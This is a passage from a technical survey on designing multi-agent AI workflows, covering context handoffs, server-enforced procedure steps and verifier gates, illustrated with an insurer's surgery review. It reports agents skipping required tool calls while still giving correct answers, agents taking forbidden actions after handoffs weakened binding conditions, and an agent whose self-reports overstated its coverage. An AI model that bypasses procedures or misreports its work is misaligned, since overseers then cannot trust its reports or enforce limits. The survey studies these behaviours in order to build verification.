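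Yan (2026) partly revised this position ten months later in *Multi-Agents*. Yan still recommends sharing as much context as possible in general, but reports that code review works best when the reviewing agent shares none of the coding agent's context. The reviewer then has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it can question a mistaken instruction that the coding agent followed. It also avoids hours of accumulated material that could distract it. Cognition's reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares context, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

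When an agent consults a stronger model for advice, Cognition instead passes on a copy of the full context, because the weaker model may not know which parts matter. Several agents can give advice, but only one makes changes. According to Yan, passing context between agents without overwhelming the receiver is still an open problem.

It seems right to me that a step continuing someone's work needs more of the history than a step checking it.

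The insurer's draft agent needs the reasons behind the findings because it continues the review. A verifier can work from just the request, the findings and the records.

Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, measured how well a model continues another agent's unfinished work from different kinds of context. The summary, the recent transcript and the structured record had the same length limit. These are the results for GPT-5.4 on 739 constructed tasks:

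| Context | Tasks on which the model met every requirement |
|---|---|
| Summary in prose | 42.8% |
| Most recent part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured record of facts, commitments and finished work | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, supplied directly | 85.3% |

The full history beat the structured record for all six models tested, which supports Yan's original argument. But GPT-5.4 did far better, reaching 85.3%, when it was given the correct state instead of having to infer it from the history. No real workflow can count on a perfect record, so that figure shows only how much a better record could help. The structured record's lead over the recent transcript is fragile. When Li and colleagues added one requirement about order status, GPT-5.4 still did better with the structured record, but the other five models did better with the recent transcript,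 although four of those five differences were within the margin of error.

### What gets lost in summaries

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studied handoffs in 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All the rules could fit in a note, yet the eighth agent did only about as well as the single agent had done after four rounds.

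Most of the loss came from summarizing summaries. Changing agents didn't cause it, because a chain that passed on the complete record did as well as the single agent. When each writer could read the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70–82% of the loss for the two strongest models in the games where the loss was largest. Telling writers to record their evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little. A rule that becomes apparent only over several rounds gets lost if each writer has seen just one round and a note.

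A summary can also mention a condition without making clear that it is binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave agents tasks with an unmet condition, such as a document that nobody was allowed to send without a security review. A reviewing agent identified the condition correctly. In one example, the handoff then described the missing approval as a formality, and the next agent tried to send the document. Simulated chains of summaries weakened or lost 97.2% of such conditions, and the receiving agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases.

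Sun and colleagues propose four fields for a binding condition: whether work must stop, what has to happen first, who can resolve it, and what to do meanwhile. Adding all four to a set of damaged handoffs cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. The explicit stop mattered most. In a separate test, adding it alone eliminated forbidden actions, while adding only the unmet requirement left the rate at 73.4%. These rates partly reflect the set-up, because the receiving agents were told to trust the handoff and not to let mere caveats stop them. For the insurer, "covered, subject to prior physiotherapy" should become a condition that blocks approval, names the missing proof and the clinician who can waive it, and has the workflow request the records.

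These results support giving each step named inputs and access to the original material. The draft agent would start with the coverage result, the findings and the risks, and could open this patient's records and the review's trace if something were unclear. Any new summary should come from those originals. The programmer still has to predict which inputs to name, though software may help. *ContextRender* (2026) describes a system that tracks which earlier tool results an agent's later actions reuse, and uses those links to choose what to show the model next.

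### Finding missing context before the run

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks for such gaps before any agent starts. Agentproof checks the arrows between steps, while this tool checks whether each step will have the information it needs. It uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

First, a language model reads each step's instructions and lists what must be true before the step and what should be true afterwards. The tool then follows the graph from the start, collecting the facts that each step should establish. If a step requires something that isn't among these facts, the tool reports the step and the missing item. In one workflow, the final step required a summary and passages with page numbers, but the step before it produced only snippets with a source. The tool also tracks which earlier conversations each step can read.

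One case study is a workflow for fixing software bugs, in which every step started in a fresh conversation. The prompt for the checking step instructed the agent to rerun "your reproduction script" and confirm the fix, but the agent's context described neither the script nor the fix. The tool flagged the missing evidence. Wang and colleagues repaired the workflow by letting the steps keep the conversation history, and GPT-5.2's success rate on 50 hard problems rose from 52% to 62%, while GLM-5's rose from 48% to 60%.

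The opposite fault appeared in a workflow for answering multiple-choice questions about research papers. Four steps each judged one option, with instructions to judge it independently of the others. But the steps shared a conversation, so the agent judging option D could already see the verdicts on A, B and C. The tool reported that this broke a rule requiring independent judgments. Since one workflow needed more shared history and the other less, no single context setting would have suited both.

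For each kind of task, Wang and colleagues also compared three workflows that passed the check with three that failed. Across five models, the passing workflows succeeded more often, by about 15 percentage points on bug fixing and 9 on questions about papers. The workflows differed in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the repairs that the missing context itself did harm. However, the repairs covered very few workflows.

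The check depends on the language model listing the right conditions. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 of these conditions by hand and found 36 errors, but correcting them didn't change whether any workflow passed. The tool also assumes that each step will do its job if it has what it needs, so it can't determine whether a finding will be true.

At the insurer, the tool could report that the last gate needs the surgeon's original request but never receives it. But only a check during the run can catch the empty `knee` field, because the design includes that field and this surgeon left it blank.

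## How much freedom does an agent keep inside a step, and what does the restriction cost?

An agent that starts a step with a complete context still makes the decisions that the workflow leaves open: what to search for, which of the permitted tools to use, how to order the sub-tasks, and whether to try again when a search fails. It may not skip the step, change the step's goal, widen its own permissions or declare the work done.

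Besides choosing which records to read, the agent in the medical-necessity review may start with any criterion and search for a physiotherapist's name if "physiotherapy" finds nothing. The insurer enforces the limits from outside the agent:

| What the review agent may not do | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Skip the review, or one of its criteria | The next step starts only after the gate, and the output format requires a finding for every criterion |
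| Change the goal, for example by approving the operation | The output format has no field for an approval |
| Widen its permissions, for example to open another patient's file | The software that runs the tools refuses the call |
| Declare the review done | The verifier at the gate decides |

The insurer could put the same limits in the prompt, but there they would be only advice.

The wording of a rule also affects how much freedom an agent keeps. Calvanese and colleagues give the example of an agent that rejects student assignments handed in late. One version of the rule prescribes three actions: look up the student's name and number, record them in a database, and email the student. Another version only prohibits deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent can then email the student before deleting the assignment, or find another way to tell them. But this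 version no longer requires the database entry, so an organisation that needs the entry still has to ask for it.

In a system that built whole applications, a planning agent wrote the specification for the other agents. An engineer at Anthropic told the planner to avoid detailed technical instructions, because a mistake in them would spread to everything built on top. It seemed smarter to the engineer to specify what the agents had to deliver and let them work out how.

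Workflow software already has a notation for this. Camunda (2025), which sells such software, gives agents an "ad-hoc sub-process", a box in a process diagram whose tasks can run in any order, repeat, or be skipped. The insurer could draw the review as such a box, with fixed arrows leading in and out. The insurer would still need the gate, because the box alone would let the agent skip an important task.

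### Right answers without the procedure

An agent can get the right answer without following the procedure it was given. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) measured how often this happened and what changed when a server controlled the order of the steps.

Schabert and Peters used SOP-Bench, which tests whether agents can follow a standard operating procedure (SOP), an organisation's written instructions for a recurring task. Nandi, Datta and colleagues at Amazon (*SOP-Bench*, 2025) built the first version by having a language model draft procedures, data and tools for ten industries, which human experts then corrected. They also added the clutter of real documents, such as outdated alternatives and tools that nobody needs. The tools are imitations that return stored answers. In 2025, two common kinds of agent completed only 27% and 48% of the tasks. The benchmark has grown since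 then, and the newer models in Schabert and Peters' experiment did much better.

Schabert and Peters ran 15,475 trials in 13 business domains with four open-weight models. They first rewrote each procedure in precise language, with exact tool names and decision thresholds. In one condition, the agent received the whole procedure in its prompt. In the other, a server released the same text one step at a time, giving the next step only after the agent had carried out the current one and reported a result. The agent kept the earlier conversation but couldn't see later steps. Unlike the insurer's workflow, this server enforces the order but relies on the agent's report that a step is finished.

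The starkest results come from a domain called "know your business", in which agents had to verify companies using a set of tools. Each model attempted 90 tasks in each condition:

| Model | Whole procedure: correct answers (without following it) | One step at a time: correct answers (without following it) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 (22) | 39 (3) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 (36) | 35 (0) |
| GLM 5 | 65 (20) | 50 (0) |
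| Kimi K2.5 | 71 (34) | 54 (0) |

When the prompt contained the whole procedure, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed the procedure. An ordinary accuracy score would count all of these as successes. The procedure's precise wording may have made answers easier to guess. In a side experiment with DeepSeek, the rewritten procedures raised accuracy from 61% to 83%, but the share of correct answers reached without following the procedure also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. Schabert and Peters think the clearer text let the model infer answers without calling the tools.

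Delivering one step at a time nearly eliminated these shortcuts, but it didn't always replace them with properly supported answers. The number of correct answers that followed the procedure rose from 37 to 54 for Kimi but fell from 37 to 35 for DeepSeek. Because DeepSeek also lost its 36 shortcut answers, its accuracy fell by about half. A company that looked only at accuracy would miss that DeepSeek's properly supported answers had barely changed.

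Whether that is a real loss depends on how the answer will be used. A review agent that marks a criterion "met" because most patients with severe arthritis meet it will usually be right. But the insurer can't show a surgeon which evidence it relied on, and the guess will be wrong for the unusual patients the review is supposed to find.

"Know your business" was the worst domain. Across the 12 domains in the main analysis, shortcuts produced 2.1–4.5% of all results when agents were given the whole procedure, and 0.2–0.3% when they were given one step at a time.

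*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) also found violations in successful runs. It re-examined runs on τ-bench, a test in which agents serve airline and retail customers. Depending on the model and the domain, 27–78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes contained a violation. The paper counts much more than skipped procedures as violations, including misstating a policy or ignoring a customer's stated preference. GPT-5 also judged most of the violations, including its own. For both reasons, the figures aren't comparable with those of Schabert and Peters.

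### What the restriction did to accuracy

Schabert and Peters call a run adherent if the agent used at least half of the tools that the task required. These are the results for the 12 domains, with the whole procedure first and one step at a time second:

| Model | Adherent runs | Runs both adherent and correct | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points (within the margin of error) |
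| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

The small model, Ministral, gained the most. It could usually carry out a single step but often failed to work out the whole procedure from a long prompt. About two-thirds of its gain came from replacing shortcut answers with supported ones, so its overall accuracy didn't improve much. The three more capable models could already follow most of the procedure on their own, and they gave slightly fewer correct answers under the restriction.

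A fixed order of steps didn't always make the agents' actions identical. Ministral followed more varied sequences of tool calls when it received one step at a time, mostly in procedures with branches. GLM went from six different sequences to one when classifying dangerous goods, a procedure without branches.

The measure of adherence is loose. If *N* is the set of tools a task requires and *C* is the set the agent called, then

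coverage = |*C* ∩ *N*| / |*N*|

and a run counts as adherent if coverage is at least 0.5. Suppose a procedure requires six tools. An agent that calls three of them passes, even if it calls them in the wrong order, enters the wrong company and ignores the replies. Schabert and Peters write that the shortcut answers used none of the prescribed tools, but the measure itself shows only that they used fewer than half.

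The threshold affects the conclusion too. Adherence improves for every model at any threshold from 0.3 to 0.7. But if a run has to include every expected tool, adherence falls from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. Schabert and Peters argue that this stricter test can't be fair because the benchmark doesn't list which tools each task needs. When they inferred the list from successful runs in one condition, the other condition looked worse. The small model took fewer shortcuts under every definition they tried, but for the capable models the drop depended on the definition.

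The experiment has other weaknesses. The agents receiving one step at a time also got extra instructions on how to handle each step, which may explain some of the difference. Schabert and Peters corrected several procedures using records of step-by-step runs on the same tasks they later used for the evaluation. Schabert works at Amazon Web Services, and Amazon researchers built the benchmark. There is good evidence that capable agents sometimes skip a procedure and still get the right answer, but weaker evidence on how completely they follow one when a server controls the order.

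### No looking ahead

The largest losses came in procedures that branch. Averaged over the four models, the share of adherent and correct runs fell by 21.6 points in video classification and by 14 points in one of two domains about referral fraud. Schabert and Peters attribute this to the agents' inability to look ahead. Suppose an agent doing the medical review has to record only how severe the arthritis is in one step, and a later step has different rules for arthritis caused by an injury. If the agent sees one step at a time, it may read past a mention of an old injury because it doesn't yet know that the injury matters.

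Their server released steps in a set sequence and didn't use the results to choose a branch. The insurer's orchestrator does use them, so it might lose less performance. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, by Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), suggests that branching alone doesn't solve the problem. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 either a whole procedure or a LangGraph workflow that supplied one node's instructions at a time. They ran 200 simulated customer conversations per condition in each of three domains. In an insurance-claims procedure with 55 nodes, the agent failed in 5% of conversations with the whole procedure and 17% with the workflow. It also failed more often with the workflow in travel booking (24% against 11.5%) and technical support (9% against 0.5%).

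Many of the insurance failures began with a wrong branch. If the workflow misclassified a claim at the start, the agent asked the wrong questions and then worked out the wrong coverage. But a model chose each branch in this workflow through an extra call, whereas the insurer's orchestrator applies written conditions to stored values. Language models also scored the conversations. GPT-4.1, used as a second judge, likewise rated the agents with the whole procedure as completing more of it and contradicting themselves less, but a judge that reads only the conversation can't verify whether a check took place. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because an agent may handle a conversation better when it sees the whole procedure and still skip a check that doesn't appear in the conversation.

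The insurer can avoid some of this loss by showing the review agent the whole procedure while the workflow enforces the order of the steps. The agent's context would then show that injuries matter later, but the agent still couldn't skip ahead to the decision step. Schabert and Peters didn't test this combination.

A fixed path also fails when someone asks for something its designer didn't anticipate. Strands Agents' *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed* reports 3,000 runs of a library assistant that renews books, built with an AWS toolkit. The fixed-graph version passed 96.6% of the runs involving a renewal. When users only asked which books they had borrowed, it failed 98% of the time, because every path in the graph led towards a renewal.

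The most successful version let the agent choose the order of its actions and checked individual ones. Before the agent could renew a book, a short program searched the log of its earlier tool calls. The program blocked the renewal if the agent hadn't checked the book's status, if another reader had recalled the book, or if the library card number was wrong, and it returned a message explaining what to fix. This version passed all 600 of its runs, while an agent with a detailed procedure in its prompt passed 99.8%. The test had only six scenarios, and the engineer who promoted the checks also designed the graph they outperformed. Still, the technique would work well within a step. The insurer could let the review agent read in any order but reject any finding that cites a page the agent never opened.

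In Schabert and Peters' experiment, delivering one step at a time took two to three times as long and cost two to three times as much, because the software resent the growing conversation at every step. For Kimi, each task took 81 seconds instead of 37 and cost 4.4 cents instead of 2.1. By contrast, Dennis and colleagues found that agents given the whole procedure cost 30–40% more than those given one step at a time, because every call included the full text. The cost therefore depends mostly on what the software resends, and with either method it is negligible for a decision about surgery.

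### How large should a step be?

Smaller steps give the workflow more control. They also create more handoffs and leave each agent with a narrower view. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested this trade-off on value-added tax. Every version had the same five sub-tasks, tools, checks and model, and only the number of agents sharing the work changed. Santos ran 40 invented cases five times each:

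| Agents | How they divided the work | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One agent did everything | 72% |
| 2 | Type of goods and country; then rate, exemptions and who pays the tax | 83% |
| 3 | Type of goods; country; then the other three together | 83% |
| 5 | One sub-task each | 77% |

The single agent's first error was most often in deciding which country's tax applied. With five agents, the first error tended to come at the end, when the last agent combined all the earlier results. The middle versions made fewer errors overall. This is only a pilot, and the middle versions' lead over the five-agent version didn't meet the standard Santos had set in advance.

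Santos also planted a false but correctly formatted record in some runs. Accuracy fell in every version, and fell most when the work was split among more agents. Timeouts did little harm in any version because the orchestrator could retry. Splitting work into small steps therefore helps with failures that a program can detect, but it can make an undetected false value more damaging.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for very small steps. The experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call made one move, and the system repeated the call until one answer led every other by three votes. A small model, GPT-4.1 mini, completed the puzzle without an error.

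Voting becomes expensive when steps are large, because every move in an answer has to be right. If each move is right with probability *p* and an agent makes *m* moves at a time, the cost per move is roughly proportional to 1/*p*^(*m*−1), ignoring small changes in the number of votes needed. At 99% per-move accuracy, making 100 moves at a time costs about 2.7 times as much per move as making one at a time, and making 1,000 at a time costs about 23,000 times as much.

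Medical review lacks most of the conditions that made this work. Meyerson and colleagues gave every agent the correct strategy and the exact position of the disks, and they could compare answers exactly. They also started with the task already divided into steps, and left open how to find a good division. The insurer could assign one agent to each criterion, but the criteria overlap. The agent checking physiotherapy might read that the patient stopped because of chest pain, and the agent judging fitness for surgery might never learn of it.

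The right step size may also change with the model, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) suggests. Anthropic's application builder at first worked on one feature at a time. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work by feature but kept the separate planning and checking agents. An organisation that changes its model should therefore test its step sizes again.

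It makes sense for the insurer to end a step where a verifier has something definite to check, where the next work needs different permissions, or where the result decides which branch to take. The medical-necessity review already ends at such a point. To justify splitting the review further, the insurer would need evidence that the agent makes errors partway through and that a check there would catch them.

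### When the procedure itself is wrong

An agent confined to one step can reliably carry out a bad instruction. Schabert and Peters found an example in a warehouse domain that they excluded from their main results. A faulty tool decided whether a package's barcode matched by testing whether the order number was even, and it disagreed with the benchmark's answers in 62 of 150 cases. When DeepSeek received one step at a time, it followed the tool and was right 45% of the time. When it received the whole procedure, it ignored the tool, read the barcode result from the input data, and was right 57% of the time. The fault became visible in the records of the step-by-step agent, while the freer agent's answers gave no sign of it.

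The insurer needs a way for the agent to object without breaking the rule. Suppose one criterion requires six weeks of physiotherapy, but the patient has a fracture in the joint that makes exercise unsafe. "Not met" is the correct finding, yet it would lead to an absurd refusal. The review's output format could therefore include a field for problems with the procedure:

```yaml
criterion: Six weeks of physiotherapy before surgery
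finding: not met
page: 112
procedure_problem:
  reason: The joint is fractured, so physiotherapy would be unsafe
  evidence: "records, p. 112"
  suggestion: Add an exception for fractures
```

If the field isn't empty, the orchestrator sends the case to a clinician and a copy of the report to whoever maintains the criteria. Filing a report must not let the agent skip the criterion or change its finding, because the agent could then easily avoid any difficult rule by reporting it.

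Calvanese and colleagues distinguish adaptation, which changes how a process handles one case, from evolution, which changes the process for all later cases. The clinician can adapt the process by waiving physiotherapy for this patient. Adding an exception for fractures to the written criteria is evolution, and the insurer should let only the people responsible for the criteria do that. Several similar reports would give them a reason to add it.

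Agents can't report faults they don't notice, so somebody also has to study the records of finished cases. In early runs in Schabert and Peters' customer-service domain, agents given one step at a time were 14 points less accurate than agents given the whole procedure. The step records showed that this was because the procedure's wording led agents to mark a complaint "escalated" before considering whether it was already resolved. Another agent, given the records of the failed runs, took less than a minute to put the test for "resolved" first, and this change cut the gap to 4 points.

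That repair was easy partly because the benchmark supplied the right answers, so the failures were already known. The insurer would have to find its own failures, for example among refusals that clinicians later overturned. It should then test any new wording on cases that weren't used to write it, since a change that fixes ten known failures could easily cause others.

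## What does a verifier check, and on what evidence?

The goal of the medical-necessity review could be a single sentence: "Make sure the patient needs the operation." A verifier can't check that, because two careful people could read the same review and disagree about whether it had succeeded. A stated outcome breaks the goal into conditions, and it helps to name the evidence that would settle each one. The insurer writes four for the review:

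| Condition | Evidence that settles it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Every written criterion has exactly one finding: met, not met or unclear | The list of criteria and the agent's form | A program |
| The cited page belongs to this patient and supports the finding | The page itself | A program for the patient number, a model for the rest |
| No other page contradicts the finding | The full records | A model that searches the records itself |
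| The agent opened each cited page before it reported the finding | The log of the agent's tool calls | A program |

None of these conditions requires that the patient qualify for the operation. A review that marks every criterion "not met" passes the gate if the pages support it. If the insurer had made "the criteria are met" a condition, the gate would reject every correct refusal and push the agent towards approvals.

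### Writing conditions that can fail

People who build tests for agents also have to turn a wish into something checkable, and their methods carry over well. *CraftBench-UE* (2026), a test for agents that build games in the Unreal Engine, accepts a task only if explicit checks can verify the requested outcome and someone can observe that outcome without seeing a solution. Its team then confirms that at least one correct solution passes every check and that the untouched starting project fails. The insurer could likewise try its conditions on an old review that its clinicians consider sound, which should pass, and on a blank form, which should fail. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, also deliberately damage sample outputs, which exposes any gate that passes everything.

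The timing and source of the conditions also matter. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a separate agent writes the acceptance criteria from the requirements before any game exists, so it can't fit them to what another agent built. A model can draft the insurer's conditions in the same way, but a well-written draft may still miss what the insurer wants. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026) treats such drafts as candidates until a person selects, edits or approves them, and suggests looking more closely where drafts from different models disagree.

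A condition can also be unfair. *CoworkerBench* (2026) counts a failed check against an agent only if the agent could have known what was expected. Its designers often found that they had broken this rule while building tasks. At the insurer, the verifier might reject a review because of a hospital letter that the agent had no permission to open, and running the review again would not change the result.

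### Checking the result and checking the process

The first three conditions concern the result of the review, and the fourth concerns how the agent got there. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) treats these as separate checks and adds a third, which is whether the two are consistent. In its example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. "The stored goal is $20,000" is a claim about the result, which a verifier can check in the saved report. "The agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total" is a claim about the process, so the verifier needs the log. The consistency check covers, for example, whether the saved total for Amazon purchases matches the data the agent retrieved.

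Some designers deliberately leave the process out of what the verifier checks. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instructs the model that writes its requirements not to invent any about method, since "if the end-state is right, the route does not matter". *Good Benchmarks* (2026) similarly advises telling an agent the desired end result and leaving the steps to it. This makes sense for changing a setting on a phone, but less sense for the insurer, because an agent can guess a finding correctly without having evidence for it.

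Every process condition can also reject good work that was done differently, so the insurer should keep only the conditions that matter even when the finding is right. It should require the agent to open the page it cites, but not to read the records in a particular order. The log can prove that the agent opened page 88, but not that the page was relevant to the finding.

### What the verdict rests on

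Checks differ in how much they depend on the agent's own account. From weakest to strongest, the usual kinds are:

| Basis of the verdict | Example at the insurer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | The agent writes "all criteria reviewed" | Anything the agent got wrong or made up |
| A model reading that report | The findings look complete and consistent | A cited page that says something else |
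| A model inspecting files or system state | The verifier opens page 88 | A misreading of the page |
| A program running a test | The form has one finding per criterion | Whatever the test doesn't cover |

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, attributes part of the ranking to the form of the evidence. An agent that rereads its own code may repeat the mistake it made while writing it. The mistake is easier to see when the agent runs the code or looks at a screenshot of the result, because the work then appears in a different form. Meiklejohn offers this as a principle and doesn't measure it.

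The ranking holds only if the check tests the right condition. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work on a command line, asks for a fast numerical routine for small matrices. The benchmark's correctness tests were programs, which are at the top of the ranking, but they still passed a faulty routine. They reset their random numbers each time, so they tried only one matrix of each size. A verifier that read the task and wrote its own test found a matrix on which the routine gave a wrong answer.

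In much office work, no program can do the important part of the checking. Reid and colleagues point out that programs can verify software and reveal its errors quickly, whereas legal work has to be checked by a qualified practitioner. Medical review is closer to law. A program can confirm that page 88 exists and belongs to the patient, but a model or a clinician has to judge whether "attended most sessions" counts as completing a course.

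### From a result to a saved record of checks

Models used as verifiers are often asked for a score. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why this helps little when the candidates are close. One score-based verifier rated 180 agent runs from 0 to 1, and 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. A score also doesn't show what the verifier looked at.

Their system, from November 2026, produces a record of individual checks instead:

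1. Software saves the agent's tool calls, its final answer and the files it left behind.
2. A model rewrites the work as a graph of claims, in which arrows show which claims rest on which others. It finishes before any check runs, so the results can't influence what gets checked.
3. A second model turns each claim into required checks. Each check has a condition, a minimum kind of evidence (the log of the agent's actions, or the delivered files themselves) and a label that says whether it is mandatory. For the final result, this model sees the task but not the agent's work, so an agent can't shrink the task to "the provided tests pass".
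4. A third model attacks the list of checks. It looks for a case in which every condition holds but the claim is false, and for a case in which the claim is true but a condition fails.
5. For each check, one model proposes a procedure, another carries it out, and another reviews whether the evidence is good enough.
6. An ordinary program computes the verdict from the reviewed evidence. No model can award a pass directly.

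The attack in the fourth step is useful even as a thought experiment. All the insurer's findings could cite real, supporting pages about the wrong knee, so the conditions need to specify which knee. A condition that demands a recent X-ray is too strict, because it would reject a patient whose MRI scan shows the same damage.

For one claim in the review, the saved record might look like this:

```yaml
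claim: The patient completed 12 weeks of physiotherapy
checks:
  - condition: Page 88 belongs to this patient
    result: holds
  - condition: Page 88 reports sessions attended, not only booked
    result: holds
  - condition: The clinic's attendance list agrees
    result: unavailable
verdict: partial
```

A claim is "verified" only if every required check holds. If the others hold but one is unavailable, the verdict is "partial". If a check crashes, times out or returns a malformed answer, it is "unverified", and a conclusive counterexample to a mandatory condition makes it "refuted". Missing evidence therefore never turns into a pass. A claim that rests on other claims takes the weakest verdict among them. With the order refuted < unverified < partial < verified, the verdict *v* on a claim *c* with premises *c*₁ to *c*ₖ is

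*v*(*c*) = min(*v*_own(*c*), *v*(*c*₁), …, *v*(*c*ₖ))

where *v*_own is the verdict from the claim's own checks. The final result is exempt from this rule, because an agent can deliver correct work after a faulty argument. The insurer would do better without the exemption, since the reasons for a refusal are part of what it delivers.

Sun, Chen and colleagues first tested the system on choosing the best of five recorded runs for each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The choice mattered for only the 36 tasks that had both passing and failing runs. The system picked a passing run on 30 of them, compared with 24 for the score-based verifier using the same underlying model and about 28 for that verifier's best published version. The scoring rule may somewhat favor the new system, because it gives credit whenever a passing run is among those tied for first place, and verdicts with a few levels probably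 tie more often than numerical scores do.

They also attached the verifier to an agent while it worked, so that the agent received counterexamples before it finished:

| Test | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (finding software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

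The agent attempted each task once in each condition, and the verifier made runs take about ten times as long. An agent given the same extra time without a verifier might have improved too, but the experiment didn't test that.

The system mistakenly accepted a repaired database after comparing it with data that the agent had also repaired. The insurer would make the same mistake if its verifier compared the findings with a summary written by the review agent. In another task, the verifier rejected correct work because the program used a standard component that the instructions hadn't listed. Giving the verifier a stronger model fixed some errors in finding and reading evidence, but not these two.

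### A verifier that may decline to answer

VeriCUA, which researchers at Google and the University of Hong Kong presented in October 2026, checks agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. It marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. It abstains if no mandatory requirement is unmet but at least one stays unknown.

VeriCUA also sorts its evidence by origin. A file, a database entry or a screenshot taken after an action is "attested" evidence. The agent's message that it has finished is "asserted" evidence, and so is a screenshot from before the action. VeriCUA can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but not to mark a requirement as met. When it has access to the machine, it needs one attested reading of stored data to mark a requirement as met, and refutations from two separate checks to mark it as unmet.

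VeriCUA explores the machine before it writes any requirements, whereas Agent-as-a-Verifier writes its conditions for the final result without seeing the finished work. Exploring can show VeriCUA where an unfamiliar application stores its notes, for example. But it could also mistake what it finds for what the user wanted, so each mandatory requirement has to follow from the user's instruction. The insurer can avoid choosing between these approaches by having people write the conditions in advance and letting the verifier explore only to find the evidence.

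The experiments compared VeriCUA with a model that looked once at the final screen and with a test program that a model wrote for each task. In each cell, the first figure is the share of failed runs that the verifier accepted, and the second is the share of successful runs that it accepted:

| Test | One look by a model | Generated test program | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% / 69.7% | 16.9% / 84.8% | 7.7% / 87.9% |
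| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% / 75.0% | 25.9% / 78.1% | 13.9% / 71.3% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% / 60.0% | 21.7% / 72.5% | 5.4% / 60.0% |

VeriCUA accepted far fewer failures, partly because the table counts abstentions as rejections. It abstained on 18% to 30% of runs, and on the two harder tests it rejected more successful runs than the generated program did. When it made a decision, it was right 89% to 95% of the time. On OSWorld, it accepted 28 runs that the official checker had marked as failures, but about 18 of those had been marked wrongly.

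On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA reached a decision on 45% of runs when it could use only the screen, and on 82% when it could also read files and databases, with no increase in false acceptances. Its advantage over other judges was smaller when it had only a recording of the run. On recorded web tasks it was right 82.7% of the time, against 81.3% for the best competing judge, and in 23% of cases it fell back on a quick first impression instead of abstaining. The insurer's verifier should therefore be able to open the patient's records, because with the findings alone it would have to guess or abstain.

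### Keeping the work separate from its acceptance

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which an agent that has finished its work can only propose that the step is done. The agent submits a claim with its evidence, including a list of what is missing. A verifier admits the claim only if eleven conditions all hold, including that the evidence is sufficient, somebody is responsible for the task, and no question that blocks it remains open. The system does not admit the claim if the agent never called the verifier or if the shared facts are out of date.

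The verifier has read-only access to everything. If it quietly repaired faulty work and then passed it, the log would no longer show checking and repairing as separate steps, and nobody would have checked the repair. VeriCUA enforces the same rule by allowing only a fixed list of read commands and comparing the inspected files before and after the check.

Nguyen and Tran acknowledge that the evidence for their design is very narrow. Of 1,800 verifications with a known outcome, 1,791 ended in success, but this 99.5% success rate doesn't measure how many tasks the system completed correctly. A single reporting source produced 1,762 of the 1,801 logged verifications. Only 17 came from production use, and eight of those ended in a block. The data support the claim that the system leaves an auditable trail, but they can't show that the gate improves the work.

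In StateGate, the agent records its claimed progress in one file, and only the orchestrator can change the separate file that holds the official record. The validator is an ordinary program that ignores the claim and inspects what the agent has saved to disk. Huang and colleagues let the validator enforce a rule only if the rule has a mechanical criterion, saved evidence can prove that the agent followed it, it matters beyond the current stage, and the gate would preserve its whole meaning. Other rules stay in the prompt.

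In a test on one security audit with a hidden flaw, StateGate found the flaw and three other set-ups did not. The most revealing failure came from a workflow with gates that relied on the agent's own report within each stage. It converted 25,232 program files into readable form but analysed only 19. StateGate converted 178 and analysed them all. With one task and one reported result per set-up, the comparison is closer to an illustration than a measurement.

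The paper's proof that compliance doesn't decline as the prompt grows still allows for errors by the gates. If each of *m* gates misjudges with probability δ, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − δ)^*m*, whatever the length of the prompt. That chance is 100% only if the gates never err. The paper also acknowledges that a gate can force an agent to open a file but can't make it understand the contents.

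### Where gates are worth their cost

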